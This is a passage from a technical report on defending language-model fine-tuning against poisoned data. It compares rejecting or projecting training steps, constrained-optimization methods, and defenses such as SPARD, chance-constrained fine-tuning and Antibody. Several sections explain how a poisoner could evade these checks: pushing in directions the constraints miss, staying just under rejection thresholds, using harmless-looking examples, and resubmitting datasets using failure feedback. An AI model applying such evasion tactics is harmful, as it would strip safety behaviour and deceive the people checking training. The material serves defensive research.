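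A single test avoids most of the computation described above, but it can still take more than a very small training job. OpenAI recommends starting with 50 training examples. If each has 500 tokens and training goes through them three times, it takes 450,000 operations per weight. A 500,000-token test takes about 1 million operations per weight, not counting any extra delay from generating text.

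When a job fails, the customer also loses the effect of the harmless data, and the category names only roughly indicate which examples to remove. An attacker can use the same feedback to revise a dataset and try again. As part of closing the service, OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from new organizations on May 7, 2026, while existing customers could continue for a limited time.

Testing intermediate checkpoints would waste less training. OpenAI saves a checkpoint after each of the last three passes through the data, mainly so that customers can choose an earlier version if the model starts to memorize its examples. Microsoft lets customers pause some fine-tuning jobs after at least one training step. Pausing creates a checkpoint, and customers can deploy it once it passes a safety evaluation or resume training later.

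Testing only once per job also allows slower, more thorough methods, such as the AI auditor in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning*, which would be impractical to run after every training step.

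## How does rejecting a step compare with projecting it?

Rejecting a step discards everything the model would have learned from it. Constrained optimization, the mathematics of minimizing one quantity while keeping others within limits, offers ways to keep the useful part. The best known is projection. If a step would take the model outside the allowed region, projection moves the model to the nearest point inside it instead. With projection, the model usually learns more from honest data that conflicts with an invariant. Rejection works better when harmful data arrives in separate batches from honest data, because projection keeps any part of a poisoned step that the invariants do not measure.

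### One problem, three answers

For each invariant *i*, define the violation as

*gᵢ*(*w*) = *mᵢ*(*w*) − *rᵢ* − *εᵢ*

where *w* stands for the weights and *m*, *r* and *ε* are the measurement, reference value and tolerance from the procedure at the start of this report. The constrained problem is then

minimize *L*(*w*) subject to *gᵢ*(*w*) ≤ 0 for every *i*

where *L* is the training loss. The weights that satisfy every condition form the allowed region. With a fixed reference model the region stays where it is. If the filter compares each step with the previous model, the region moves along with the model, and the standard theory no longer applies.

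A problem with two weights shows how the methods differ. Let the loss be

*L* = ½[(*x* − 3)² + (*y* − 3)²]

with the single constraint *y* ≤ 1. Without the constraint, the best point is (3, 3). With it, the best point is (3, 1), where the loss is 2. Training starts at (0, 0), where the loss is 9, with a learning rate of 0.5.

The gradient at the start is (−3, −3), so the candidate step leads to (1.5, 1.5), which breaks the constraint. A filter that only rejects the step goes back to (0, 0) and computes the same step again, so the loss stays at 9 forever. In real training, the next batch would give a slightly different step, but the model remains stuck if most batches push it in the same direction.

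Retrying with a smaller step helps at first. Halving the step leads to (0.75, 0.75), which the filter accepts. The next accepted point is about (0.89, 0.89), and the steps keep shrinking as the model approaches (1, 1), where the loss is 4. Training stalls there because shrinking a step reduces the harmless movement in *x* and the forbidden movement in *y* by the same factor.

Projection treats the two directions separately. It replaces (1.5, 1.5) with the nearest allowed point, (1.5, 1). The next steps lead to (2.25, 1) and (2.625, 1), and the model converges to (3, 1), halving the remaining distance with each step.

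### The case for rejection

In that example the data is honest and conflicts with the constraint. Now suppose the loss on the honest data is lowest at (3, 0), well inside the allowed region, and the model is already there. A poisoned batch then produces an update that would move the model to (−1, 2.5). Rejection leaves the model at (3, 0), where its loss on the honest data is 0. Projection corrects *y* to 1 but accepts the whole move in *x*, so the model ends up at (−1, 1) and its loss on the honest data rises to 8.5.

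Later honest batches would pull *x* back toward 3. But if *x* controlled a backdoor, honest batches would hardly affect it, so the damage would remain.

Projection has an advantage over rejection when a batch mixes honest and poisoned examples. Suppose the model is at (0, 0) and a batch contains nine honest examples, each with gradient (−3, 0), and one poisoned example with gradient (0, −30). The average gradient is (−2.7, −3), so the candidate step leads to (1.35, 1.5). Rejection discards the step, while projection moves the model to (1.35, 1), which keeps all the progress from the honest examples in this batch. An attacker who can put one such example in every batch could stop the model from learning anything under rejection, but not under projection.

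Even here, projection lets the attacker use up the tolerance that was meant to absorb measurement noise. The honest examples would have left *y* at 0, and the poisoned one raised it to the limit.

### Penalties and multipliers

A developer can also leave every step alone and change the loss. A penalty method minimizes the training loss plus a charge for violations, such as ½*ρ*(*y* − 1)² whenever *y* exceeds 1. In the example, the minimum then lies at

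*y* = (3 + *ρ*)/(1 + *ρ*)

which is 2 for *ρ* = 1 and 1.02 for *ρ* = 99. The model gets close to the limit but never quite meets it. A strong penalty also requires a lower learning rate. At 0.5, any *ρ* above 3 makes *y* overshoot back and forth instead of settling.

A penalty proportional to the violation, rather than to its square, can give exactly the right answer. In the example, any *ρ* of at least 2 puts the minimum at *y* = 1. The developer of a real model doesn't know the right value in advance, and the result can depend heavily on it. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot to run in a circle without leaving a safe area. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot violated the safety constraint by an enormous margin, and with a weight of 5, it never learned to earn any reward.

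A penalty is also vulnerable to poisoning, since it only discourages violations and a batch with a large enough gradient can outweigh it.

Lagrange multipliers adjust the price during training. The software minimizes *L*(*w*) + *λg*(*w*) and after each step updates the multiplier *λ*:

new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + *αg*(*w*))

where *α* is a second learning rate. The price rises while the model violates the constraint and falls while there is room to spare. In the example it settles at 2, which is also the rate at which the best achievable loss would fall if the developer relaxed the limit slightly.

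The multiplier method can exceed the limit before it settles. If *λ* starts at 0 and both learning rates are 0.5, *y* climbs to 2.5 by the third step and doesn't return below the limit until the seventh. Achiam and colleagues saw the same pattern in their robots, where the method usually ended with an acceptable robot but safety costs spiked during training. Those spikes may be tolerable if nobody uses the model until training is over.

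### Projection onto a linearized constraint

Projecting onto *y* ≤ 1 is easy because the region has a straight edge. The set of weights for which a language model refuses 99% of harmful requests has no such simple boundary, and finding its nearest point would be a hard optimization problem. One exception is the method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, which gives every weight a certified interval, so projection only has to move any weight that has left its interval back to the nearer end.

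In other cases, the software can approximate the edge by a straight line. For a proposed weight change *u*, the violation after the step is roughly *g*(*w*) + ∇*g* · *u*, where ∇*g* is the gradient of the violation. If this estimate is zero or less, the step goes ahead unchanged. Otherwise, the nearest change that brings the estimate to zero is

*u*′ = *u* − [(*g*(*w*) + ∇*g* · *u*) / ‖∇*g*‖²] ∇*g*

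where ‖∇*g*‖² is the sum of the squared entries of ∇*g*. In the example, *g* is −1 at the start, ∇*g* is (0, 1) and *u* is (1.5, 1.5). The estimated violation is 0.5, and the formula gives *u*′ = (1.5, 1), as before.

When the edge of the allowed region is curved, the estimate is slightly wrong at every step. Suppose the region is a disk of radius 1 and the model is on its edge. A step tangent to the edge has an estimated effect of zero, but it ends slightly outside the disk because the edge curves away. Each such step of length 0.1 raises the squared distance from the center by 0.01, so 100 steps double it from 1 to 2. Smaller steps reduce the error but don't eliminate it. Taking 1,000 steps of 0.01 covers the same total length and raises the squared distance only to 1.1.

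Safety measurements can be much more curved than that. In the earlier example of a step that cuts a model's refusal probability from 99% to 50%, the linear estimate of the rise in loss was 0.05 and the true rise was 0.68. With a tolerance of 0.1, linearized projection would leave that step unchanged because the estimate is within the tolerance.

### Gradient Episodic Memory

The best-known use of this idea in neural networks comes from continual learning, where a model learns one task after another and tends to forget the earlier ones. This work is related to update filtering, but it doesn't test filtering as a defense because the data is trusted. In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) store some examples from each earlier task and require that the loss on them not rise. The stored examples serve as check sets, with one invariant per task.

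Let *g* now be the gradient on the new data and *gₖ* the gradient on the stored examples of task *k*. If

*g* · *gₖ* ≥ 0 for every earlier task *k*

the step should not raise any of the old losses, and the software takes it. Otherwise, it replaces *g* with the nearest vector that satisfies all the conditions. This vector always has the form

*g̃* = *g* + *v*₁*g*₁ + *v*₂*g*₂ + …

where no *vₖ* is negative. The software therefore has to find only one number per task. One of the networks had about 1.1 million weights, but with 20 tasks the problem has at most 19 unknowns.

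The researchers tested Gradient Episodic Memory on 20 tasks made from handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. After one pass through the data, it reached an average accuracy of 86% across all tasks, compared with 53% for ordinary training. After five passes per task, accuracy on earlier tasks had fallen by an average of 2 points with the method and 40 points with ordinary training. One pass took 135 seconds with the method instead of 11, mainly because it had to compute a gradient for every earlier task at each step.

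Accuracy also depended on the amount of stored data, rising from 49% with 200 examples to 65% with 5,120 on a set of small color images. The method relies on the stored examples being representative of the earlier tasks, just as an update filter relies on its check set being representative of the behavior it protects.

Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, made the method much faster by replacing the separate conditions with one. Their version draws a random batch from all the stored examples and computes its average gradient, *g_ref*. If *g* · *g_ref* is negative, the new gradient becomes

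*g̃* = *g* − [(*g* · *g_ref*) / (*g_ref* · *g_ref*)] *g_ref*

For instance, if *g* is (−2, 1) and *g_ref* is (2, 1), their inner product is −3 and the formula gives (−0.8, 1.6). That vector's inner product with *g_ref* is zero, so to a first approximation the step leaves the average loss on the stored examples unchanged.

A step that helps on average can still make one task worse. Suppose two invariants have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a batch has gradient (−1, 3). The average condition holds, so A-GEM takes the step, which raises the first loss and lowers the second. The original method would change the gradient to (0, 3) and protect both. Chaudhry and colleagues describe this as a trade-off, because the stricter rule sometimes blocks steps that would help on average. For safety invariants the stricter rule seems preferable, because a developer would not want to accept worse refusals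 of one kind of request in exchange for better refusals of another.

*Two Complementary Perspectives to Continual Learning* (2023) argues that Gradient Episodic Memory wastes its stored data by using it only as a constraint, when the model could also train on it. The same argument could apply to an update filter's check set of trusted examples, but any examples the model trains on can no longer provide an independent test.

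Projection already weakens the check set's independence. A decision to accept or reject a step reveals one bit about the check set, while a projected step contains a multiple of the check set's gradient, which has one number for every weight. The model can therefore overfit to the check inputs much faster. A careful designer would compute the projection with one set of trusted examples and test the result on another.

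### Testing a step after computing it

Optimization researchers have long used accept-or-reject tests, mainly because their formulas for a good step are approximations. A trust-region method limits the length of each step, then compares the actual improvement with the predicted one. If the loss rises, or falls by much less than predicted, the method rejects the step, reduces the length limit and tries again. It would reject the step in the earlier one-weight example, where the gradient predicted that the loss would fall by 6 but it rose by 3.

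A line search keeps the direction and shortens the step until it passes. The usual test, the Armijo condition, accepts a fraction *t* of the proposed change *u* if

*L*(*w* + *tu*) ≤ *L*(*w*) + *γt* (∇*L* · *u*)

where *γ* is a small positive number. The last term is negative, so the loss must fall by at least a set share of the predicted reduction. Adding the condition *gᵢ*(*w* + *tu*) ≤ 0 gives an update filter that retries with smaller steps.

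Such a filter can stall, as it did near (1, 1). *Line Search Filter Methods for Nonlinear Programming* (Wächter and Biegler, 2003) describes a similar failure in established algorithms. When the proposed direction keeps pointing out of the allowed region, the algorithm can take only a smaller and smaller fraction of each step. It can then converge to a boundary point that is neither a solution nor the closest it could get to satisfying the remaining constraints.

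Their remedy builds on the "filter method" from Fletcher and Leyffer's *Nonlinear programming without a penalty function* (2002). It accepts a step that reduces either the loss or the total violation, so it needs no penalty weight. To prevent cycling, it keeps a list of earlier pairs of loss and violation, and a new point must improve on each pair in at least one of the two values. If no step length is acceptable, the version by Wächter and Biegler enters a restoration phase, which ignores the loss and only reduces the violation.

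In the two-weight example, the first step to (1.5, 1.5) cuts the loss from 9 to 2.25 and creates a violation of 0.5. An update filter would reject this step, but a filter method can accept it and repair the violation later. Wächter and Biegler proved that, under mild assumptions, any point the method settles on satisfies the constraints.

That rule works for an engineering calculation in which only the final answer matters. It works poorly for untrusted data, because training on a poisoned batch nearly always lowers the loss on that batch. The restoration phase is more useful. When an update filter with a fixed reference model has used up its tolerance and rejects every update, a few steps on trusted safety examples could restore some of that tolerance so that training can continue.

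### Constrained policy optimization

The robots mentioned above learned their policies (rules for choosing actions) by reinforcement learning. Achiam and colleagues wanted to limit a safety cost throughout training, not just at the end. Their method, constrained policy optimization, combines a linearized constraint, a trust region and a line search. Each update looks for the weight change *u* that solves

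maximize *a* · *u* subject to *c* + *b* · *u* ≤ 0 and ½ *u*ᵀ*Hu* ≤ *δ*

where *a* is the gradient of the reward, *b* is the gradient of the cost, and *c* is the current cost minus its limit. The matrix *H* expresses how strongly a weight change alters the policy's choices, so the second condition keeps the new policy close to the old one.

The software then shortens the step until estimates from recorded trials satisfy the limits. If the policy is so far over the cost limit that no step in the trust region would bring it back within the limit, the software takes a recovery step that only reduces the cost.

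The method followed the cost limit almost exactly in the simpler tasks and approximately in the others. The tasks used a simulated point, four-legged robot and simple humanoid, and each had only one constraint. The policies were small networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units.

Achiam and colleagues also proved a limit on how far one update can exceed the permitted cost *d*:

new cost ≤ *d* + √(2*δ*) · *γε* / (1 − *γ*)²

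Here *γ* is the discount factor, which gives later costs less weight, and *ε* is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any situation. The bound can be very loose. With *δ* = 0.01, *γ* = 0.99 and *ε* = 0.1, it permits an excess of 140. If the cost of each action is at most 1, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound rules out nothing. The good experimental results came from the approximation and the line search, and the theorem does little to explain them.

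Later methods use the same techniques. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) first takes the step that is best for the reward and then projects the new policy onto the constraint set. Constrained policy optimization limits only an expected cost, and Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?* that this can still allow individual violations. A language model could likewise keep its average refusal rate while failing on one rare kind of request. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024) aims to satisfy the constraints in individual states with high probability. It too follows every update with a line search, because approximation errors can make even a recovery step break the constraints.

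### Switching between two goals

A switching method never combines the loss and the constraint in one step. If the violation is within a tolerance *τ*, it takes an ordinary training step. Otherwise, it takes a step that reduces the violation:

*w* ← *w* − *η*∇*L* if *g*(*w*) ≤ *τ*, and *w* ← *w* − *η*∇*g* if not

In the two-weight example, with *τ* = 0, the first training step moves the model to (1.5, 1.5), and a constraint step brings it to (1.5, 1). The next training step moves it to (2.25, 2), and two constraint steps bring it back to (2.25, 1). The allowed points approach (3, 1), but from the second training step on, two of every three points lie outside the allowed region. A lower learning rate keeps those points closer to the region.

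Unlike an update filter, a switching method keeps the bad step and uses later steps to try to reduce the violation. It needs no copy of the old model and no projection, which makes it attractive for large networks, but the model may violate the constraints at any given moment. *Primal subgradient methods with predefined stepsizes* (2023) notes that even the final answers of one such scheme will probably break some of the constraints slightly.

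The basic method comes with a guarantee for convex problems, in which a straight line between two points on the graph of the loss or of a constraint never passes below the graph. Such problems have no misleading local minima. According to *Advances in Low-Memory Subgradient Optimization* (2019), the method comes within *ε* of the best allowed loss after at most

2*M*²Θ² / *ε*²

steps, rounded up, where *M* limits the steepness of the loss and the constraint, and Θ measures the distance from the start to the solution. Ten times the accuracy can therefore take a hundred times as many steps.

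*A switching proximal gradient method for constrained difference-of-convex optimization problems* (2026) extends the idea to problems in which each function is one convex function minus another, and solves them through a series of convex approximations. *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization* (2026) applies switching to models that many participants train together. The largest violation among the participants determines which kind of step everyone takes, so a single dishonest participant could presumably stop the others from learning by reporting a large violation in every round.

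### Staying inside the region

A safe gradient flow changes the direction of training before the model reaches the edge. Allibhoy and Cortés (2022), in *Control-Barrier-Function-Based Design of Gradient Flows for Constrained Nonlinear Programming*, treat training as continuous motion and choose the velocity *u* at each moment to solve

minimize ½‖*u* + ∇*L*‖² subject to ∇*g* · *u* ≤ −*αg*(*w*)

where *α* is a positive number. The model moves as nearly as possible in the direction that lowers the loss, but its speed toward the edge may not exceed *α* times its remaining distance from the limit. Deep inside the region this condition rarely matters. At the edge it forbids any outward movement. A model that starts inside never leaves, and if it starts outside, the violation shrinks exponentially.

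In the two-weight example with *α* = 1, the loss alone would give a velocity of (3, 3) at (0, 0), and the condition reduces it to (3, 1). The model then moves in a straight line toward (3, 1). Discrete steps at a learning rate of 0.5 take it to (1.5, 0.5), (2.25, 0.75) and so on, without reaching the limit.

Discrete steps cause trouble when the edge is curved, as they did on the disk. Wang and Fazlyab (2025), in *Anytime-Feasible First-Order Optimization via Safe Sequential QCQP*, add a term that turns the direction inward:

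∇*g* · *u* ≤ −*αg*(*w*) − *κ*‖*u*‖²

where *κ* is a positive number. Suppose the model is at (1, 0) on the edge of the disk, and the loss falls fastest in the direction (0, −1). The original condition allows exactly that direction, and a step of any length then leaves the disk. With *κ* = 1, the direction becomes about (−0.29, −0.71), and every step up to full length stays inside.

Wang and Fazlyab's algorithm then runs a line search that accepts a step only if it satisfies every constraint and lowers the loss enough. An update filter that retries with smaller steps applies the same test. The algorithm proposes a better direction, so it doesn't stall as the filter does. They proved that the accepted fraction of each step never falls below a fixed minimum, whereas with the original condition it can shrink to zero.

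### Which guarantees survive in a deep network

| Method | What the theory promises | What the promise requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection after a test | Every accepted model is in the allowed region | Accurate measurements |
| Projection onto the region itself | Training reaches the best allowed model | Convex loss and region, suitable steps |
| Projection onto a linearized constraint | The check loss does not rise | Exact check gradients, very small steps |
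| Filter method with line search | Training ends in the allowed region | Smooth functions, accurate derivatives |
| Constrained policy optimization | Violations stay below a bound | Exact estimates and an exact solution of each update |
| Switching | Training gets close to the best allowed loss | Convexity, in the standard result |
| Safe gradient flow with line search | Every model is allowed, and training settles | A start inside the region, smooth functions, exact gradients |

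Deep networks satisfy few of these requirements. Their loss is not convex, ReLU units give it kinks, and the software estimates every gradient from a sample. In *humancompatible.train* (2025), Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues found no algorithm with guarantees for training under all these conditions. Weaker guarantees are possible without convexity. Wang and Fazlyab's result, for example, guarantees only that training settles at a point where no small allowed step would reduce the loss, and that point may be far from the best one.

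The methods can still work without a guarantee. Kliachkin and colleagues trained a small network to predict whether people in Virginia earned more than $50,000. In each of five marital-status groups, the share of people predicted to earn more than that had to stay within 5 percentage points of the overall share. A switching method and a variant of the Lagrange multiplier method both kept the network within these limits. With the settings used, the multiplier method lowered the loss faster.

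Rejection keeps its guarantee because it tests the model after the step, when the result already reflects curvature, kinks and noisy training gradients. The remaining error is the sampling error of the check set. The same test can follow a projected step, as it already does in constrained policy optimization. An update filter that combined the two would compute a candidate step, project it using one set of trusted examples, apply it to a copy of the model, and reject it if the copy fails on another set.

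### When an attacker chooses the gradient

All of these methods assume that the training loss is worth minimizing, but a poisoner can influence that loss and its gradient. In a safe gradient flow, the condition on *u* limits movement toward the edge of the allowed region whatever the training gradient is. The model therefore stays in the region even if an attacker chooses that gradient, provided the constraint and its own gradient come from trusted data. However, the method no longer guarantees a good model, because it may be minimizing the attacker's loss.

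An attacker can still influence anything the constraints don't measure. If a poisoned gradient points slightly against a trusted one, with a cosine of −0.1 between them, projection removes the conflicting part and leaves a vector with 99.5% of the original length (√(1 − 0.1²)). Even with a hundred constraints, a step in a model with billions of weights can satisfy them all in a vast number of directions.

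An attacker can also push in the same direction at every step. These pushes add up, while random errors in honest gradients mostly cancel out, as the effects of honest examples did in the malware detector. Where the edge of an allowed region is curved, an attacker could repeatedly push in the direction where the linear estimate is most wrong, a pattern that honest data is unlikely to produce.

Tests of the training loss give no protection either. The Armijo condition checks whether a step lowers the loss on the current batch, and a successful poisoned step does lower it. A filter meant to require progress as well as safety should measure progress on trusted data.

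The size of the violation may help decide whether to project a step or reject it. An honest batch that conflicts with an invariant will often exceed the tolerance only slightly, and projecting its update keeps the useful part. If a batch exceeds the tolerance by far more than honest batches ever do, rejecting the whole update is safer, since the part that the constraints don't cover probably came from the same source. An attacker who knew the rejection threshold could stay just below it, but would then have to spread the harm over more steps.

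## Do constrained updates keep a language model safe on poisoned fine-tuning data?

In published tests, constrained updates mostly kept language models safe. Two methods kept harmful answers near or below the starting model's level when 10% to 50% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful, though sometimes with a large loss of task accuracy. These are the tested methods most similar to an update filter for language models. However, they repair training steps instead of rejecting them, and the defender in these tests had safety data that closely resembled the attacker's data.

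### The standard experiment

Researchers start with a model trained to answer harmful requests safely. They mix a set share of harmful requests, paired with compliant answers, into the data for a useful task, such as solving math problems or sorting news articles by topic, and fine-tune the model on the mixture. Then they send the model new harmful requests and record the harm rate, which is the share that get a harmful answer. They also measure accuracy on the task, because a model that learns nothing from fine-tuning stays safe too. They compare the results with those of a model trained on the same data without a defense.

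Harm rates from different papers are not comparable. Some researchers have a language model grade each answer, others use a trained classifier, and others only check whether the answer begins with a typical refusal.

### SPARD: test, then repair

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, describe a method that repeats four steps:

1. Take an ordinary training step on a batch of customer data, from weights *w* to *w*⁺.
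2. Draw a trusted safety example (a harmful request with a safe answer) and measure its loss *ℓ* at *w*⁺.
3. If *ℓ* is at most a fixed limit *τ*, keep *w*⁺.
4. Otherwise, compute the gradient *g* of that loss and move to *w*⁺ − *αg*.

The size of the correction is

*α* = min((*ℓ* − *τ*)/‖*g*‖², *η*)

An update filter with one invariant would also carry out the first three steps. In the fourth, it would return to *w*, while SPARD applies the linearized projection from the previous section, with *α* capped at *η*.

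In the experiments, that limit, *η*, was 0.00005, the same as the learning rate. If the safety loss is 0.1 too high, the full correction fits under the limit only when the gradient's length is at least 45 (√(0.1/0.00005)). With a shorter gradient, SPARD takes an ordinary training step on the safe answer and goes on to the next batch without testing again. Removing the limit lowered the average harm rate from 9% to 5% but lowered math accuracy from 86% to 82%, so the limit evidently cut many corrections short. In practice, SPARD works much like the switching methods described earlier. Chen and colleagues argue that any remaining violation triggers another correction at the next step.

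Each of SPARD's tests used only one safety example. This limited the added training time to 8.1% but made each result very noisy. A filter that rejected whole steps based on such noisy results would discard a lot of good data, whereas a wrong result in SPARD causes only a small, unnecessary safety step.

The main experiment used grade-school math problems, with harmful examples equal to 10% of the original data. The table gives averages over four sets of harmful examples, for a Qwen model with 7 billion weights and a Llama model with 3 billion.

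| Method | Harm rate, Qwen | Math accuracy, Qwen | Harm rate, Llama | Math accuracy, Llama | Training time, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 19% | 78% | 31% | 62% | – |
| No defense | 88% | 87% | 91% | 72% | 253 min |
| SafeInstr | 74% | 86% | 82% | 72% | 260 min |
| SafeGrad | 30% | 86% | 72% | 64% | 391 min |
| Lisa | 19% | 78% | 24% | 65% | 278 min |
| SPARD | 9% | 86% | 12% | 71% | 274 min |

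SafeInstr mixes a few safe examples into the training data. SafeGrad removes the part of the training gradient that conflicts with a safety gradient, much as A-GEM does for old tasks. Lisa alternates between training on customer data and safety data while holding the weights close to their earlier values.

SPARD also had the lowest harm rate in smaller tests on science questions, sentiment classification and programming, and on models with up to 14 billion weights. The benefit varied, and on sentiment classification the harm rate fell only from 44% to 22%.

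The Qwen model was safer after fine-tuning with SPARD than before it, so SPARD also provides safety training beyond preserving existing safety. Simply mixing the same kind of selected safety examples into the training data resulted in a harm rate of 75%. But those examples made up only about 3% of the data, while SPARD can take a safety step after every batch. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the threshold and how much from the additional safety training.

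### How closely the safety data matched the attack

SPARD selects its safety examples with the customer's dataset in view. Each candidate gets a relevance score *q*, its similarity to the closest example in that dataset. The method then looks for a set of examples that are relevant but differ from one another. For two candidates whose similarity to each other is *s*, the score of the pair is

(*q*₁*q*₂)⁸ × (1 − *s*²)

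Suppose two candidates each have a relevance of 0.95 but are nearly duplicates, with *s* = 0.9. Their score is 0.08. Two candidates that each have a relevance of 0.9, with *s* = 0.5, score 0.14, so the method ranks the more varied pair higher.

The customer's dataset includes the poison, and a harmful request in the safety pool will usually resemble the poisoned examples more than a math problem. The selection therefore tends to pick safe answers to the kind of request the attacker used. This was easy in the experiment because the safety pool and the poison came from the same four collections. In two of them, each harmful request has both a safe and a harmful answer, so the pool could contain a safe answer to the same request the attacker had poisoned.

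A defender who has to guess what an attacker will do would have less suitable safety data. Chen and colleagues tested a similar case by running the same correction with safety examples unlike the customer's dataset. The harm rate averaged 59%, compared with 9% for their own selection, 16% for random examples from the pool, and 88% without a defense. The correction evidently generalizes somewhat, but much of the protection depends on having safety data that resembles the attack.

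### Limiting how many answers get worse

SPARD applies its threshold to the safety loss on whichever example it draws, so over many steps it mainly controls typical behavior. In *Beyond Average Safety*, Entesari and Fazlyab (2026) instead try to limit how often safety gets worse.

Suppose a defender has 100 harmful requests, each with a safe answer. After fine-tuning, the loss on the safe answer has fallen by 0.5 for 80 requests, stayed the same for 10 and risen by 4 for 10. The average change is zero, so a limit on the average would not detect the change. But a rise of 4 divides the probability of the safe answer by about 55 (e⁴). If the model used to give the safe answer 95% of the time for those last 10 requests, it now does so less than 2% of the time.

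Their method, chance-constrained fine-tuning, requires that

the share of requests with Δ > *τ* is at most *α*

where Δ is the rise in loss since the start of fine-tuning, *τ* is the largest acceptable rise and *α* is the permitted share of exceptions. The experiments used *τ* = 0.1 and *α* = 5%. The example breaks this rule because 10% of the requests got much worse.

A count has no useful gradient, since it stays constant until a request crosses the limit and then jumps. The researchers therefore replaced it with a ramp that is never below the count:

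the average of max(1 + *β*(Δ − *τ*), 0) is at most *α*

With *β* = 10, the main setting, the ramp simplifies to 10 × max(Δ, 0). The constraint then limits the average rise in loss to 0.005, counting every improvement as zero. So the method as tested still limits an average, but the limit is very strict, and improvements on some requests cannot offset increases in loss on others. In the example, this average is 0.4, or 80 times the limit.

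At each step, the software draws ten customer examples and ten safety examples. If the training gradient would break the constraint, the software corrects it with a safe gradient flow. Entesari and Fazlyab set the flow's constant *α* from the previous section (*κ* in their notation) to one divided by the learning rate. This makes the correction the same linearized projection that SPARD uses, but applied before the step. A batch of ten safety examples can easily miss rare failures. If the model fails on 5% of the safety requests, about 60% of batches will contain none of them (0.95¹⁰). The experiments also used a variant of Adam, whose rescaling can undo a correction, as an earlier example showed.

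The main test was much harsher than SPARD's, with half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples harmful. Training went through them 20 times, for 2,000 steps in total. These are the results on math problems:

| Model | Starting harm rate | Starting accuracy | Harm rate, no defense | Accuracy, no defense | Harm rate, constrained | Accuracy, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 4 billion weights | 35.0% | 17.0% | 63.7% | 63.3% | 36.0% | 26.7% |
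| Qwen, 9 billion weights | 54.6% | 25.0% | 68.1% | 30.0% | 54.8% | 32.5% |
| Llama, 8 billion weights | 78.6% | 17.5% | 89.4% | 35.5% | 79.4% | 26.8% |

The constraint kept the harm rate within about a point of its starting value. On the smallest model, it also prevented most of the accuracy gain from fine-tuning. On two easier tasks, classifying sentiment and news topics, the harm rate also stayed near its starting value, and the models learned nearly as well as they did without a defense.

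However, the starting models were not very safe. Before the attack, the researchers had trained each model on safe answers from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful requests with safe and unsafe answers. By their own measure, this training raised the harm rate of the larger Qwen model from 43% to 55% and that of the Llama model from 55% to 79%. Holding a model's harm rate at 79% shows that the constraint can keep the rate steady, but it is weak evidence that the constraint would protect a model that reliably refuses harmful requests.

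It is also unclear how much the exact limit matters. In a test on sentiment classification, some settings were so strict that even the starting model broke the constraint, yet the harm rate was 30% to 32%, about the same as with the main settings. As with SPARD, repeated training on safe answers may account for much of the benefit. The competing defenses differed in several other ways, so the results don't show how much better it is to limit bad cases than to limit an average.

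The method doubled the time per step. A version with a Lagrange multiplier avoids the separate gradient calculation, but its harm rate on math problems was 38%, compared with 30% for the original method in the same test.

### Giving suspect examples less weight

A trained model already has some ability to recognize harmful requests. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Antibody*, use it to decide how much each training example should count. For a request *x* with training answer *y*, they calculate

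*r* = log(*p*(*y* | *x*) / *p*(refusal | *x*))

where *p* is the probability that the current model gives to an answer. The score is low when the model would rather refuse than give the answer in the training data. Each example's weight is e^*r* divided by the total of e^*r* over the batch.

Suppose a batch has three harmless examples with a score of 2 and one harmful example with a score of −1. The harmful example gets a weight of 1.6%, instead of the 25% it would get if all four counted equally. The software recalculates the weights for every batch, so they adapt as the model learns the task. But if harmful examples weaken the model's tendency to refuse, their weight rises. Antibody tries to prevent this by training the model before fine-tuning so that harmful examples produce small gradients and the model keeps refusing after a simulated harmful step.

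When a Llama model with 7 billion parameters was fine-tuned on math problems mixed with 20% poisoned data, its harm rate was 23.9% without a defense and 1.2% with Antibody. The special training without the refusal part reduced the rate to 13.0%, adding the weights reduced it to 4.4%, and adding the refusal part accounted for the rest of the reduction. Accuracy was 15.1% with Antibody and 10.9% without a defense. Fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26, and preparation took 5.8 hours instead of one, but a provider would have to prepare each model only once.

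Antibody did worse on general instructions, where the harm rate was still 24%. Honest instructions are more varied than math problems, so they may be harder to tell apart from harmful ones. The method also worked less well when Entesari and Fazlyab raised the poisoned share of the data to half. On math problems, the smaller Qwen model's harm rate rose from 20% after the special preparation to 52% after fine-tuning. When they replaced Antibody's weights with their constraint on the same prepared model, the harm rate was 35%, but accuracy fell from 38% to 20%.

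Antibody's weights depend only on how an example looks to the model. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), an attack with only ten harmless-looking question-and-answer pairs removed safety behavior about as effectively as openly harmful data. A model would be unlikely to refuse such questions, so Antibody might not reduce the weight of these examples. They could still raise a safety loss measured after the training step, which would trigger a correction in SPARD. Neither the Antibody paper nor the SPARD paper tested this attack.

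### Protecting part of the weights

Another group of defenses restricts which changes fine-tuning can make. Suppose a model's refusals depend on the sum of two weights, and the new task depends on their difference. The software can rewrite the two weights as a sum and a difference, then freeze the sum and train only the difference. Freezing one of the original weights wouldn't protect the sum, because changing the other would still change it.

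Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, apply this idea to whole layers. They record activations on harmful requests with safe answers, use the main directions of those activations as new coordinates, and freeze the 10% of coefficients that affect the safety loss most. After they fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama model this way on ordinary math data, attacks designed to get around its refusals succeeded 6.9% of the time, compared with 20.8% after normal fine-tuning. Accuracy fell from 41% to 39%. Freezing important weights without changing the coordinates reduced attack success to 9.2%, so the new coordinates account for only part of the benefit. The main experiments used no poisoned data.

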